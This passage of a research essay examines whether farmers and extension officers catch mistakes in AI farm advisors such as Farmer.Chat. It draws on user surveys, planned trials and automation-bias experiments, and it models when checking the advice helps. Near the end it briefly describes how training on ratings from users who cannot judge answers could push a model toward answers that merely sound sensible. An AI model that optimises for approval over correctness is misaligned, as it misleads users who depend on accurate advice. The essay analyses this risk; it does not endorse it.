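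This is good evidence that language models can answer many questions about small farms correctly. It is weaker evidence about the advice farmers receive, because the questions were in clear written English and the test did not involve speech recognition, translation or photographs. Digital Green has built a larger set for Bihar, which had 5,000 vetted questions and answers in English and Hindi by April 2025. It could at least be used to test models in Hindi, which farmers there speak.

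Collis and colleagues also had trouble finding questions with only one right answer. The right amount of fertilizer for a maize field depends on what grew there before, what the farmer has already applied and what she can afford. A chatbot's answer can therefore be wrong for her field even if an agronomist would rate it highly. She is well placed to catch such a mistake because she knows the field's history and her budget. The Balinese seaweed farmers who turned down a charity's unprofitable advice had the same advantage.

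None of these tests shows how often recommendations are wrong in ordinary use, so nobody can work out how many bad recommendations farmers accept.

### Diagnosis from a photograph

Urmila Devi, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, told the World Bank that she used to depend on someone else whenever she saw a problem in her crop. Now she takes a picture and gets advice immediately. This is much more convenient, but she no longer consults another person, who might have noticed something that wasn't in the picture.

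The scores from Singh and colleagues and the agronomists' ratings cover questions asked in words, so they don't measure how often a diagnosis from a photograph is right. Collis and colleagues report that Digital Green has also begun image evaluations, using a collection of 25,000 images.

A farmer can roughly check a diagnosis herself by sending a second photograph of the same leaf. A different diagnosis would be a warning, though two matching diagnoses could both be wrong.

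A long, careful explanation is poor evidence that the model interpreted the picture of the leaf correctly, because its reasoning may be sound even if it misread the picture. The farmer's own inspection is most valuable for catching this kind of error, since she can turn the leaf over or cut open the stem.

Sometimes the software gives no diagnosis. One Kenyan user sent Farmer.Chat a picture of a diseased avocado and learned that the app did not cover avocados. She was disappointed, but a confident guess could have done her more harm.

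### What 450 Kenyan users said

The most detailed evidence about users comes from the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) by 60 Decibels, a company that surveys the customers of development projects. Interviewers phoned 450 people in Kenya who had used the Farmer.Chat app at least once that year.

These users were not typical farmers. Just over half had been to a polytechnic or university, and 72 percent were men. Only 19 percent of the people selected for the survey responded, and those who liked the app may have been more willing to do the 40-minute interview.

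Two thirds of the farmers gave Farmer.Chat 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it, and 82 percent called its recommendations very trustworthy. Collis and colleagues summarize a survey of more than 800 users across the Kenya and Bihar pilots, who were similarly enthusiastic. A third of those users had trouble understanding some of the information, and this was more common among those with less schooling.

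60 Decibels also tried to find out what farmers had done with the advice. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the chatbot's answers. Interviewers, who saw only the questions, asked the farmer whether she remembered them and what she had done afterwards. Analysts later compared her account with the chatbot's answers.

Two thirds of the farmers said they had acted on an answer, and 49 percent described an action that at least partly matched the advice. The analysts compared the actions of 282 farmers with the advice and found a complete match for 39 percent of them, about 110 people or a quarter of everyone interviewed.

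Some of the other farmers may have misremembered the advice, lacked the money to follow it or had a good reason to do something else. One farmer bought pesticides although Farmer.Chat had recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies. The survey didn't assess whether the recommendations were right, so it can't separate sensible refusals from mistakes.

Some farmers' stories show how hard it is to learn from the results. One asked how many meals a day a dairy cow should have, and Farmer.Chat suggested two or three balanced ones. He told the interviewer that he had raised the daily ration from 50 to 70 kilograms and added young maize plants, and that milk production had risen from 18 to 22 litres. Neither change appears in the answer that 60 Decibels prints. Another farmer treated a cow's ear with garlic and oil on the chatbot's advice and then called a vet. The cow recovered, but the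 farmer can't tell from this whether the garlic helped.

### Confidence without a test

In the survey, 83 percent of farmers also said the app had made them "much more confident" about how they farmed. But so did 79 percent of those who had not applied any of the advice, so the confidence can't have come only from seeing good results.

In the survey, 61 percent of farmers said that all or most of the advice was new to them. They may have learned a great deal from it, though the survey did not test their knowledge. But farmers are poorly placed to judge advice on a subject that is new to them, and their growing confidence could make them less inclined to try.

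Very few users reported catching a mistake. When asked about problems with the app, eight of the 450 mentioned inaccurate information. Of the 137 who had not applied any advice in the past month, about 1 percent gave inaccuracy as a reason.

Perhaps the advice was nearly always right, or perhaps farmers seldom noticed when it was wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of recommendations were wrong and each farmer had received 20. The share of farmers with at least one bad recommendation would be

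1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent,

or about 290 of the 450. Eight complaints would then suggest a very low hit rate, although some farmers may have caught an error and not thought to mention it. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, about nine farmers would have received a bad one, and eight complaints would be impressive. The survey fits both cases because nobody knows the true error rate.

Smaller studies found that some users do check the advice. In group discussions and interviews with active users in Kenya, Singh and colleagues heard that trust often grew after people tried the advice on a small part of their land. Some users also stayed sceptical when the advice differed from what they already knew. Such checking is much closer to how Iowa's farmers tested hybrid maize than to how Warangal's growers bought cotton seed. Other users saw no need to check, including a lead farmer who said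 the answers were "100% correct".

Farmers can also check the app's advice with other people, but the app may give them less reason to. One man in the 60 Decibels survey said he confirmed recommendations with his agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies, before following them. An agrovet is a separate source, though it profits from selling pesticide. Another man was pleased that he no longer had to ask people for farming advice.

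High, Singh and Nemes (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, used Farmer.Chat, an app Singh works on, as a case study of how farmers learn. They concluded that the app makes advice easier to get and more personal, but still leans towards one-way communication with individuals. They want it to support "double-loop" learning, in which people question the assumptions behind their actions as well as adjusting the actions themselves. For example, a farmer whose spray fails might ask whether she has identified the right pest before asking for a stronger spray.

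### Extension officers ask the chatbot too

Farmers who doubt an AI advisor can check its advice with an extension officer, if one is available, but many officers, for example in Kenya, now use AI advisors themselves. In India, an AI-supported pest surveillance system advises more than 10,000 extension workers and, according to Indiagri, covers 73 crops and 436 pests.

No officer could know 436 pests well, so such a system can help even an expert. Officers in Kenya told Singh and colleagues that farmers often asked about things the officers hadn't been trained in. Active users who advised others, such as officers and lead farmers, used to search online, verify what they found or consult a supervisor. With Farmer.Chat they get an answer at once, and they said this made them more efficient and confident.

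Looking things up and asking supervisors was slow, but it taught officers and gave them a second opinion. If the chatbot replaces these habits, officers could lose some of the knowledge that makes them worth consulting, or new officers might never acquire it. This is a guess by analogy with other professions. Neither Singh and colleagues nor 60 Decibels tested officers' knowledge before and after they began using the chatbot.

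Officers have few other ways to keep up their skills. *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, notes that most get little or no further training once they start work. In March 2025 the three held group discussions with about 30 officers from seven African countries to learn how officers diagnose a farmer's problem. The officers described asking questions, listening and adjusting their reasoning until they understood the underlying problem.

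Asking the farmer for missing information is a separate skill, and chatbots have been weaker at it. Collis and colleagues list it among the abilities that language models still need to improve. An officer who hears that maize leaves are turning yellow might ask when the farmer last applied fertilizer or whether the field floods. If the officer just types "yellow maize leaves" into a chatbot, those questions may go unasked.

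The chatbot can also make the officer's second opinion worthless. Suppose an officer working from her own knowledge would catch six out of ten wrong diagnoses. If she instead asks the same chatbot the same question and passes on the reply, she may catch none, and the farmer will think two sources agree.

Farmers also pass the advice on to each other. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79 percent of users had shared Farmer.Chat's advice in the past month, and about a third of those had shared it with more than ten people. Among Kenyan farmers in the survey, 45 percent named friends, family and community members as trusted sources, while 33 percent named extension workers. Farmers may therefore hear a mistaken answer from a neighbour without knowing that it came from a chatbot.

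Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, argue that farmers and extension officers need to understand roughly how these apps work and what their limits are. This knowledge could make an officer more willing to question an answer, but she would still need to know enough about maize to tell which answers to reject.

### Three trials under way

Randomized trials of AI advisors in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria should provide much better evidence by early 2028. All three assign whole villages at random, which makes it less likely that farmers in the comparison group will hear the advice from neighbours.

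The Kenyan trial, which Abate (2025) registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County. Some villages get Farmer.Chat, some get a video of a local farmer meant to encourage new ways of thinking, some get both and some get neither. The trial runs for two growing seasons and ends in March 2027. Its main outcomes include farmers' knowledge, the practices they adopt and their "decision-making capabilities".

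This trial could show whether access to the chatbot raises or lowers what farmers know. It will best measure their unaided performance if they answer without their phones, but the public registration doesn't say whether they will. The effect may also be hard to detect if few farmers use the chatbot. If regular users lost six points on a knowledge test but made up a third of the farmers in their villages, the village average would fall by only two points.

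For the trial in Ethiopia, described in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, Abate and colleagues (2026) plan to follow about 2,600 households and more than 300 extension officers in 317 villages until January 2028. In one group of villages, only the officers learn to use the chatbot Farmer.Chat. In another, the officers also introduce it to farmers. The remaining villages get neither. Comparing the groups will show whether farmers benefit when their officer has the chatbot, and whether they benefit more when they also have it themselves.

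The trial will measure farmers' knowledge and their confidence in their decisions. If confidence rises and knowledge doesn't, farmers may be trusting the advice more without getting better at judging it. It is unclear from the registration whether the officers will also take a knowledge test. The trial is unlikely to detect modest gains in income, since it can reliably detect only a rise in farm revenue of about 21 percent or more. By comparison, earlier digital advice raised yields by about 4 percent on average.

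*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial in northern Nigeria of how a chatbot should talk about risk. The trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages and ends in December 2027. Every household can use a chatbot. In a quarter of the villages, it gives a single estimate of what fertilizer will earn. In the others, it also explains how returns vary with harvests and prices. Some of these farmers also watch a short video about risk, and others play a game in which they invest in fertilizer, see what they earn and are encouraged to ask the chatbot about the odds.

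Farmers who know the odds may judge the advice more fairly. If a chatbot says only that fertilizer will be profitable, a farmer who loses money in a dry year may conclude that the advice was bad. If it says that she will lose money in three years out of ten, she can see the dry year as one of those three. But the odds are harder to prove wrong, because she would need many seasons to discover that the true figure was five years out of ten.

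The Nigerian trial will measure trust, fertilizer use, profits and how well farmers understand risk. Every village gets the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having it makes farmers better or worse at deciding for themselves.

None of the three public registrations lists a test that gives farmers deliberately wrong advice, or one that measures how they manage after the chatbot is taken away. The Kenyan and Ethiopian trials could add a simple version of the first test to their final surveys. They could show every farmer the same ten recommendations, including a few wrong ones, and ask which she would follow. Researchers could then compare answers from villages with and without the chatbot, and no one would have to apply the wrong advice to a real crop.

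## What lets a user notice a bad recommendation?

The best evidence on how people catch bad advice comes from experiments on doctors, consultants and members of the public. Most of these experiments were too short for participants to lose skill, and the failures they found occurred when participants were deciding whether to follow the advice.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* shows that someone who knows the right answer can still follow a bad recommendation. Radiology residents, who are doctors in training, classified breast images alongside an AI system's risk estimate, which was sometimes wrong. When residents classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the treatment plan that matched the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. They classified the image incorrectly but chose the right plan in only 4.3 percent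 of evaluations. A farmer could likewise recognize a stem borer and still buy armyworm spray because her phone recommended it.

### Knowing the subject

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

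Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

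These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided. A rating also counted as wrong if it was off by a single step on the scale. Sánchez points out that the experiment tested responses to a simulated product. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases.

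Knowledge protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine doctors reading brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way. But each group gave only 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without it.

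Outside medicine, expertise has given less protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and members of the public were wrong 75.5 percent of the time.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the largest experiment on professionals, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's ability, those with GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work.

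Another task was designed to be outside the AI's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading on its own, and the notes contained the details needed to see why. About 84 percent of consultants without AI got the right answer. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right, a drop of more than a fifth.

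The consultants with AI had the same notes as their colleagues without it, whose results suggest that most of the AI users could have solved the problem alone. A short course on how to use the AI didn't help. About 60 percent of those who took the course were right, compared with 70 percent of those who had the AI but no training.

### Mistakes that leave nothing to check

Whether a user notices a mistake also depends on whether the AI added something wrong or left something out. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas.

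In 14 mammography cases, the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader caught 71 percent of these cancers unaided and 39 percent with the AI. In another 14 cases, the AI had marked healthy tissue, but these false marks did not make readers less accurate. The median reader correctly cleared 21 percent of these women unaided and 39 percent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows images of one healthy woman on which the AI had placed three false marks. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did with it.

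A reader can examine a false mark and reject it, but when a mark is missing, as in colonoscopy, she has no particular spot to check. The readers looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with a fall of 32 percentage points, so they may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

The order of the readings could also explain this. All the readers worked without AI first, and if they were more reluctant to call women back the second time, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

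### Forming a judgment first

In many experiments on advice, people give an answer, see the AI's answer and then give a final one, so researchers can see who changed their minds. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this design to study advice from several AI systems. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptance only where someone's first answer differed from the AI's, since a person who already agreed was not swayed by the advice.

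People who are more confident in their first answer seem less likely to switch to the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, among 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. If someone with a confidence of 3 had a 60 percent chance of switching, the chance would be about 47 percent at 4 and 34 percent at 5.

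More confident people were harder to sway in general, even after the researchers accounted for whether the AI and the person's first answer were right. This protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. The analysis was small and unplanned, and the researchers did not assign people to be confident.

The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's, and says this protection against anchoring takes the least effort. It helps a farmer only if she knows enough to make an informed guess. If she has never seen an armyworm or a stem borer, she learns little when her guess differs from the phone's.

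### How sure the advisor says it is

An AI advisor could help by marking which of its answers are doubtful. Its stated confidence would have to vary from one answer to the next and be calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

Suppose an app gives 200 diagnoses, 100 with 90 percent confidence and 100 with 60 percent. If it is well calibrated, 10 of the first group and 40 of the second are wrong. A farmer who inspects her plants only when the app's confidence is 60 percent will check 40 of the 50 wrong diagnoses. If the app instead reported 75 percent every time, it would still be calibrated overall, because 150 of the 200 diagnoses are right, but its confidence ratings would not help her choose which plants to inspect.

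*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that this was not enough to improve people's decisions, which may depend on whether they have knowledge the model lacks. A farmer who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful still has to find out what is wrong with the plant.

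*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". If the model hedges every answer, though, the hedges are no more informative than a confidence score that is always 75 percent.

An AI system's scores can also mislead users. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 from a mammography system doesn't mean an 87 percent chance of cancer. A farm chatbot that mishears a question about mushrooms as one about mosquitoes could assign high confidence to its answer, even though the answer is to the wrong question.

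### Time and a reason to look

Some people could check the advice but have little reason to. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Respondents described 936 occasions on which they had used it and reported thinking critically on 59 percent of them, for example by comparing an answer with a manual.

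In the survey, people were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task at hand. The odds halved with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference, although the survey is sometimes summarized as showing that people who trust AI think less critically. The odds of reporting critical thinking rose by about 30 percent with each point of people's confidence that they could do the task themselves, and by about 36 percent with each point of confidence that they could evaluate the AI's output.

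Respondents also explained why they had not checked. Lee and colleagues counted 44 who mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Eleven said checking wasn't their responsibility, in one case because another part of the team did it. And 58 said they found the answers hard to inspect, often because they didn't know enough about the subject.

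All of this is self-reported, and Lee and colleagues noticed that respondents sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the result. Nobody checked whether the AI's answers were right, so people who reported no critical thinking may not have missed any errors. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI makes people less careful, or whether people become confident in it on tasks where checking has rarely turned up a mistake.

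Skipping a check can be quite sensible. Checking pays if

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *h* is the chance that the check will reveal it, *L* is the loss avoided and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose 5 percent of a phone's recommendations are wrong, a farmer would catch 60 percent of those by walking to the field, and each catch saves her $20. The walk is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60 on average. If the phone improves until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, the walk is worth 12 cents, and she will probably stay at home.

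Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people accept wrong advice less often when checking is more worthwhile. Warnings seem to help less. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights an experiment suggesting that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

### Why explanations often fail

In experiments, giving people an AI's reasons has often made them more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The reasons are supposed to help users notice a bad answer by letting them judge whether the reasoning makes sense.

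Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. This is how often people went against it:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | Right answers rejected (false rejection rate) |
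|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people less likely to reject an answer, whether it was wrong or right. Sources made people more likely to reject wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones, as a good check should. People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when the answers came with sources.

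The hit rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants were often inclined to make the same mistake as the AI. In the same way, a farmer might share an AI's mistaken belief that ragged holes always mean armyworm.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar problem when people could consult the evidence for an answer. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, about 30 percent of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had another AI's explanation of the answer.

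People given the explanation were fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for those given the full article, but they accepted 86.5 percent of the answers although only 70 percent were right. People given the article accepted 71.5 percent, and those given the paragraphs accepted 64.7 percent. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81 and 86 percent.

That similarity hides a large difference in the hit rate. If exactly 30 percent of answers were wrong,

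hit rate = (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

By this estimate, people rejected about 74 percent of wrong answers with the full article, 81 percent with the paragraphs and only 41 percent with the explanation. They also rejected about 9, 16 and 2 percent of right answers, respectively. All three pairs of rates give a *d′* of roughly 1.8 to 2.0. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that the explanation made people much readier to accept both right and wrong answers and hardly changed how well they could tell them apart.

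The explanation reduced accuracy mostly on lists and summaries. It made no significant difference on simple facts, such as where a study took place, presumably because people could see whether the place matched.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow right advice more often, 74.6 percent of the time instead of 69.9 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the tutoring experiment, the tutors' advantage over the public was no longer significant when the AI added only written reasoning.

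A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so fluency is not evidence that the answer is correct. Visual explanations can have the same problem. Pesapane notes that a heat map shows where a system found something suspicious but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Explanations people can check

Users can sometimes notice a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts itself. In its answer about Brazil, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Kim and colleagues found that people were more often right when a wrong answer came with a contradiction like this. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also said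 they took logical fallacies in the explanations as a sign that the AI was unreliable. But only three of Kim and colleagues' 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and better models will probably contradict themselves less often.

Making people work with the explanation can also help. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

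For a farmer, the most useful explanation would cite something she can check on the plant. Given "This is fall armyworm, because the caterpillar has a pale upside-down Y on its head", she can look for the Y, and if it is missing, she has caught the mistake. "This is fall armyworm, because warm weather and young maize favour it" sounds just as informed, but it wouldn't help her catch the mistake, because it would be equally true if the pests in her field were borers.

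### A second source

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment helped users notice errors because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Forty-five participants said they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it. Yet people opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and many said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Like a fluent explanation, an unopened link can make an answer more convincing without helping the user check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which users took citations as a sign of accuracy.

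Farmers have sources that don't depend on the app, such as the label on a pesticide bottle or a neighbour who has grown the same variety. The label is especially useful for checking a dose, because the farmer has it in her hand before she mixes anything, but it doesn't help her decide whether she needs to spray.

### Seeing what happened

If nothing reveals the mistake beforehand, the user may still learn from the result and judge the next recommendation better. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy they observed and the accuracy they had been told to expect.

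But observed results can mislead a user who sees only some of them. A farmer who follows a recommendation to spray finds out how the sprayed field does, but not how it would have done unsprayed, which she needs to know to judge the advice. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line every time they disagree with the AI, so that after a year they can see where it fails. This works in a clinic because later tests often show who was right, whereas some mistakes on a farm are never discovered.

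### Which farm mistakes are hardest to notice?

Here are five mistakes an AI advisor could make, from easiest to hardest to notice. The order follows from how crops and pests behave, and nobody has tested it on farmers.

| Bad recommendation | Check before acting | What the farmer sees afterwards | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too much weedkiller or fertilizer | Read the label or ask a neighbour | Scorched or dying plants | Within days or weeks |
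| Planting before the rains have settled | Ask neighbours and look at the forecast | Gaps where seedlings have died | Within weeks |
| Planting too late | Ask neighbours when they are planting | A smaller harvest than in fields sown earlier | At harvest |
| Slightly too little fertilizer | Compare with local guidelines or a soil test | Perhaps a slightly smaller harvest | At harvest, if ever |
| A spray the crop doesn't need | Look for the pest and count it | A healthy crop | Probably never |

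A gross overdose is easy to notice because the damage appears quickly and matches where the farmer sprayed. If she sprayed half the field and that half turns brown, she has little doubt about the cause.

A wrong planting date takes longer to notice, and the farmer may blame bad weather instead. But neighbours rarely all plant on the same day, so she can compare her field with theirs. The comparison fails if she and her neighbours all follow the same app. It also doesn't reveal harm to the neighbours, such as the pests that spread on Bali when farmers staggered their planting.

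A farmer can hardly tell from her harvest that a fertilizer dose was slightly too low. If the low dose cut yields by 5 percent, and yields varied as much as cotton yields did in Warangal, a comparison would need about 1,100 fields at each dose to detect the loss reliably. Her best chance to catch the mistake is before she spreads the fertilizer.

A needless spray is even harder to notice, because the crop stays healthy and the farmer concludes that the phone's advice was right. Even if spraying causes a later outbreak, as it did in Indonesia, she will probably just spray again. She could learn more by leaving a strip unsprayed, though insects move between strips. Because insecticide costs money, she also has a reason to look for the pest before spraying.

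If the advisor makes the opposite mistake and recommends not spraying when caterpillars are already in the whorl, the farmer soon sees chewed leaves. Farmers are therefore likely to notice advice to spray too little and to overlook advice to spray too much. If they complain about the mistakes they notice and the deployer adjusts the advice to satisfy them, the advice could drift towards more spraying, even though everyone is responding honestly to what they see.

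## When does it matter that the skill is lost?

A farmer who can no longer tell a stem borer from an armyworm loses nothing if her phone always can. People have let reliable tools replace many skills without harm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of cursive writing and changing gears by hand, and adds that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time people could spend learning a useful one.

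Evidence on older tools is mostly reassuring too. Besides the classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematics, Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. People may stop using technology as their minds fail, so this doesn't show that technology protects them, but it is hard to reconcile with widespread harm. Generative AI might have a different effect because it can take over more of the thinking, but that is still a hypothesis.

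In farming, the alternative to an AI advisor is often no advisor, or a shopkeeper who earns commission on pesticide. Suppose a farmer working alone misdiagnoses 30 percent of her crop problems, and an AI advisor misdiagnoses 5 percent. Even if she forgets everything she knew and accepts every AI diagnosis, she will make a sixth as many mistakes as before. A ministry that withheld the advisor to protect her skills would leave her worse off.

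The loss matters when her old skill would have caught some of the mistakes the phone still makes, and when she has to manage without the phone.

### When checking makes things worse

Let *e* be the share of the advisor's recommendations that are bad, *h* the share of those that the user catches (her hit rate) and *f* the share of good ones that she overrides (her false rejection rate). If she does the right thing whenever she rejects bad advice and the wrong thing whenever she rejects good advice, she errs on a share of decisions equal to

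*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If she accepts everything, she errs on a share *e*. Checking therefore beats blind acceptance only if

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

Here are some invented figures for a user who wrongly overrides 2 percent of good advice:

| Share of advice that is bad | Errors if she accepts everything | Errors if she catches 60% of bad advice | Errors if she catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
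| 1% | 1% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.6% | 17.6% |

When 5 percent of the advice is bad, checking reduces errors only if the user's hit rate is more than 19 times her false rejection rate. The user who catches 60 percent of the bad advice meets this condition, but the one who catches 20 percent would make fewer errors if she stopped checking. When only 1 percent of the advice is bad, the required ratio rises to 99. Even a user who caught every mistake would then do harm by checking if she also overrode 2 percent of the good advice, because she would cause about twice as many errors as she prevented.

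A better advisor thus needs a more expert checker. A less expert user can still avoid doing harm by overriding the advisor only when she is almost certain, but she then catches few of its mistakes. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if the 60 percent user followed the best policy for overriding an advisor with a 1 percent error rate, she would catch about a fifth of its mistakes. She would also override some correct advice, so her error rate would fall only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

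As an AI advisor improves, its user gets less practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of workers who take over when AI fails. In the model, the fastest rate at which workers can learn is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the AI's reliability. Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent cuts that maximum rate to about a fifth.

This arithmetic gives every error equal weight, but some errors often do more harm than others. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the required ratio for the 1 percent advisor falls from 99 to about 10. A farmer might sensibly follow her phone's advice on how far apart to plant her beans but still check any advice that involves a poison.

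### One mistake, 500 farmers

The formula also treats each user separately, although an AI advisor can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Suppose an app recommends a harmful dose to 500 farmers, and each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of noticing and reporting it. Taken one at a time, these farmers are hopeless checkers. But the chance that at least one of them reports the mistake is

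1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

If the deployer then corrects the dose, one farmer's knowledge can protect all the others. So a decline in skill that hardly affects any single farmer could matter a great deal to the group. If each farmer's chance of noticing the error fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of a report would fall to about 39 percent.

The farmers needn't all be equally skilled. Five who each had a 60 percent chance of noticing the mistake would together be about as likely to catch it as 500 who each had a 1 percent chance. A district could let most of its farmers forget about pests if a few kept looking and could warn the others.

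These figures are also invented, and the calculation fails if the farmers all miss the same mistake. That may happen if all 500 learned about pests from the same app, just as whole districts of Indonesian rice growers caused planthopper outbreaks by spraying. The calculation also fails if nobody acts on reports. The bad dose would draw about five complaints, but if 2 percent of farmers wrongly complained about good advice, a good answer sent to the same 500 people would draw ten, so somebody at the deployer has to know enough to tell which complaints are right.

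A single system serving many places has a related weakness. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) models AI systems that pool what people know. In the model, systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data reliably improved learning, and replacing them with one global system worsened learning about at least one topic. In farming, the equivalent might be replacing several regional apps, which would at least make different mistakes, with one national app.

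### How the loss can feed on itself

Rinta-Kahila's team, whose earlier work found that accountants had forgotten routine tasks, has studied why one accounting firm didn't notice and respond when its staff were losing a skill it needed. The firm used software that calculated depreciation on its clients' buildings, cars and machines, and printed the result in a form that matched the tax office's own.

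Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two vicious circles. In the first, an accountant relies on the software, finds that it works and stops paying attention to what it does. As her skill fades, the task becomes harder for her to do or even follow, which gives her more reason to rely on it. One accountant recalled tuning out during training sessions because the software had already thought everything through. She and her colleagues were still legally responsible for the reports they submitted.

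The second circle involves management. The software saved time and produced no visible errors, so managers saw no reason to require training or test anyone's skills. They made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and only encouraged the others to attend outside courses. This made it easier for the accountants to stop paying attention, and the firm became more dependent on the software.

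The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this feature. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because people felt they could always look something up later.

The account explains convincingly how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but it is based on one firm and on what people remembered afterwards. Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and nobody tested them before or during the years of reliance.

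AI systems could add a third circle, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a danger for AI agents. Developers commonly train language models on people's feedback. If farmers who can't judge an answer rate it highly because it sounds sensible, the next version of the model may be more likely to repeat it.

### Tipping points in models

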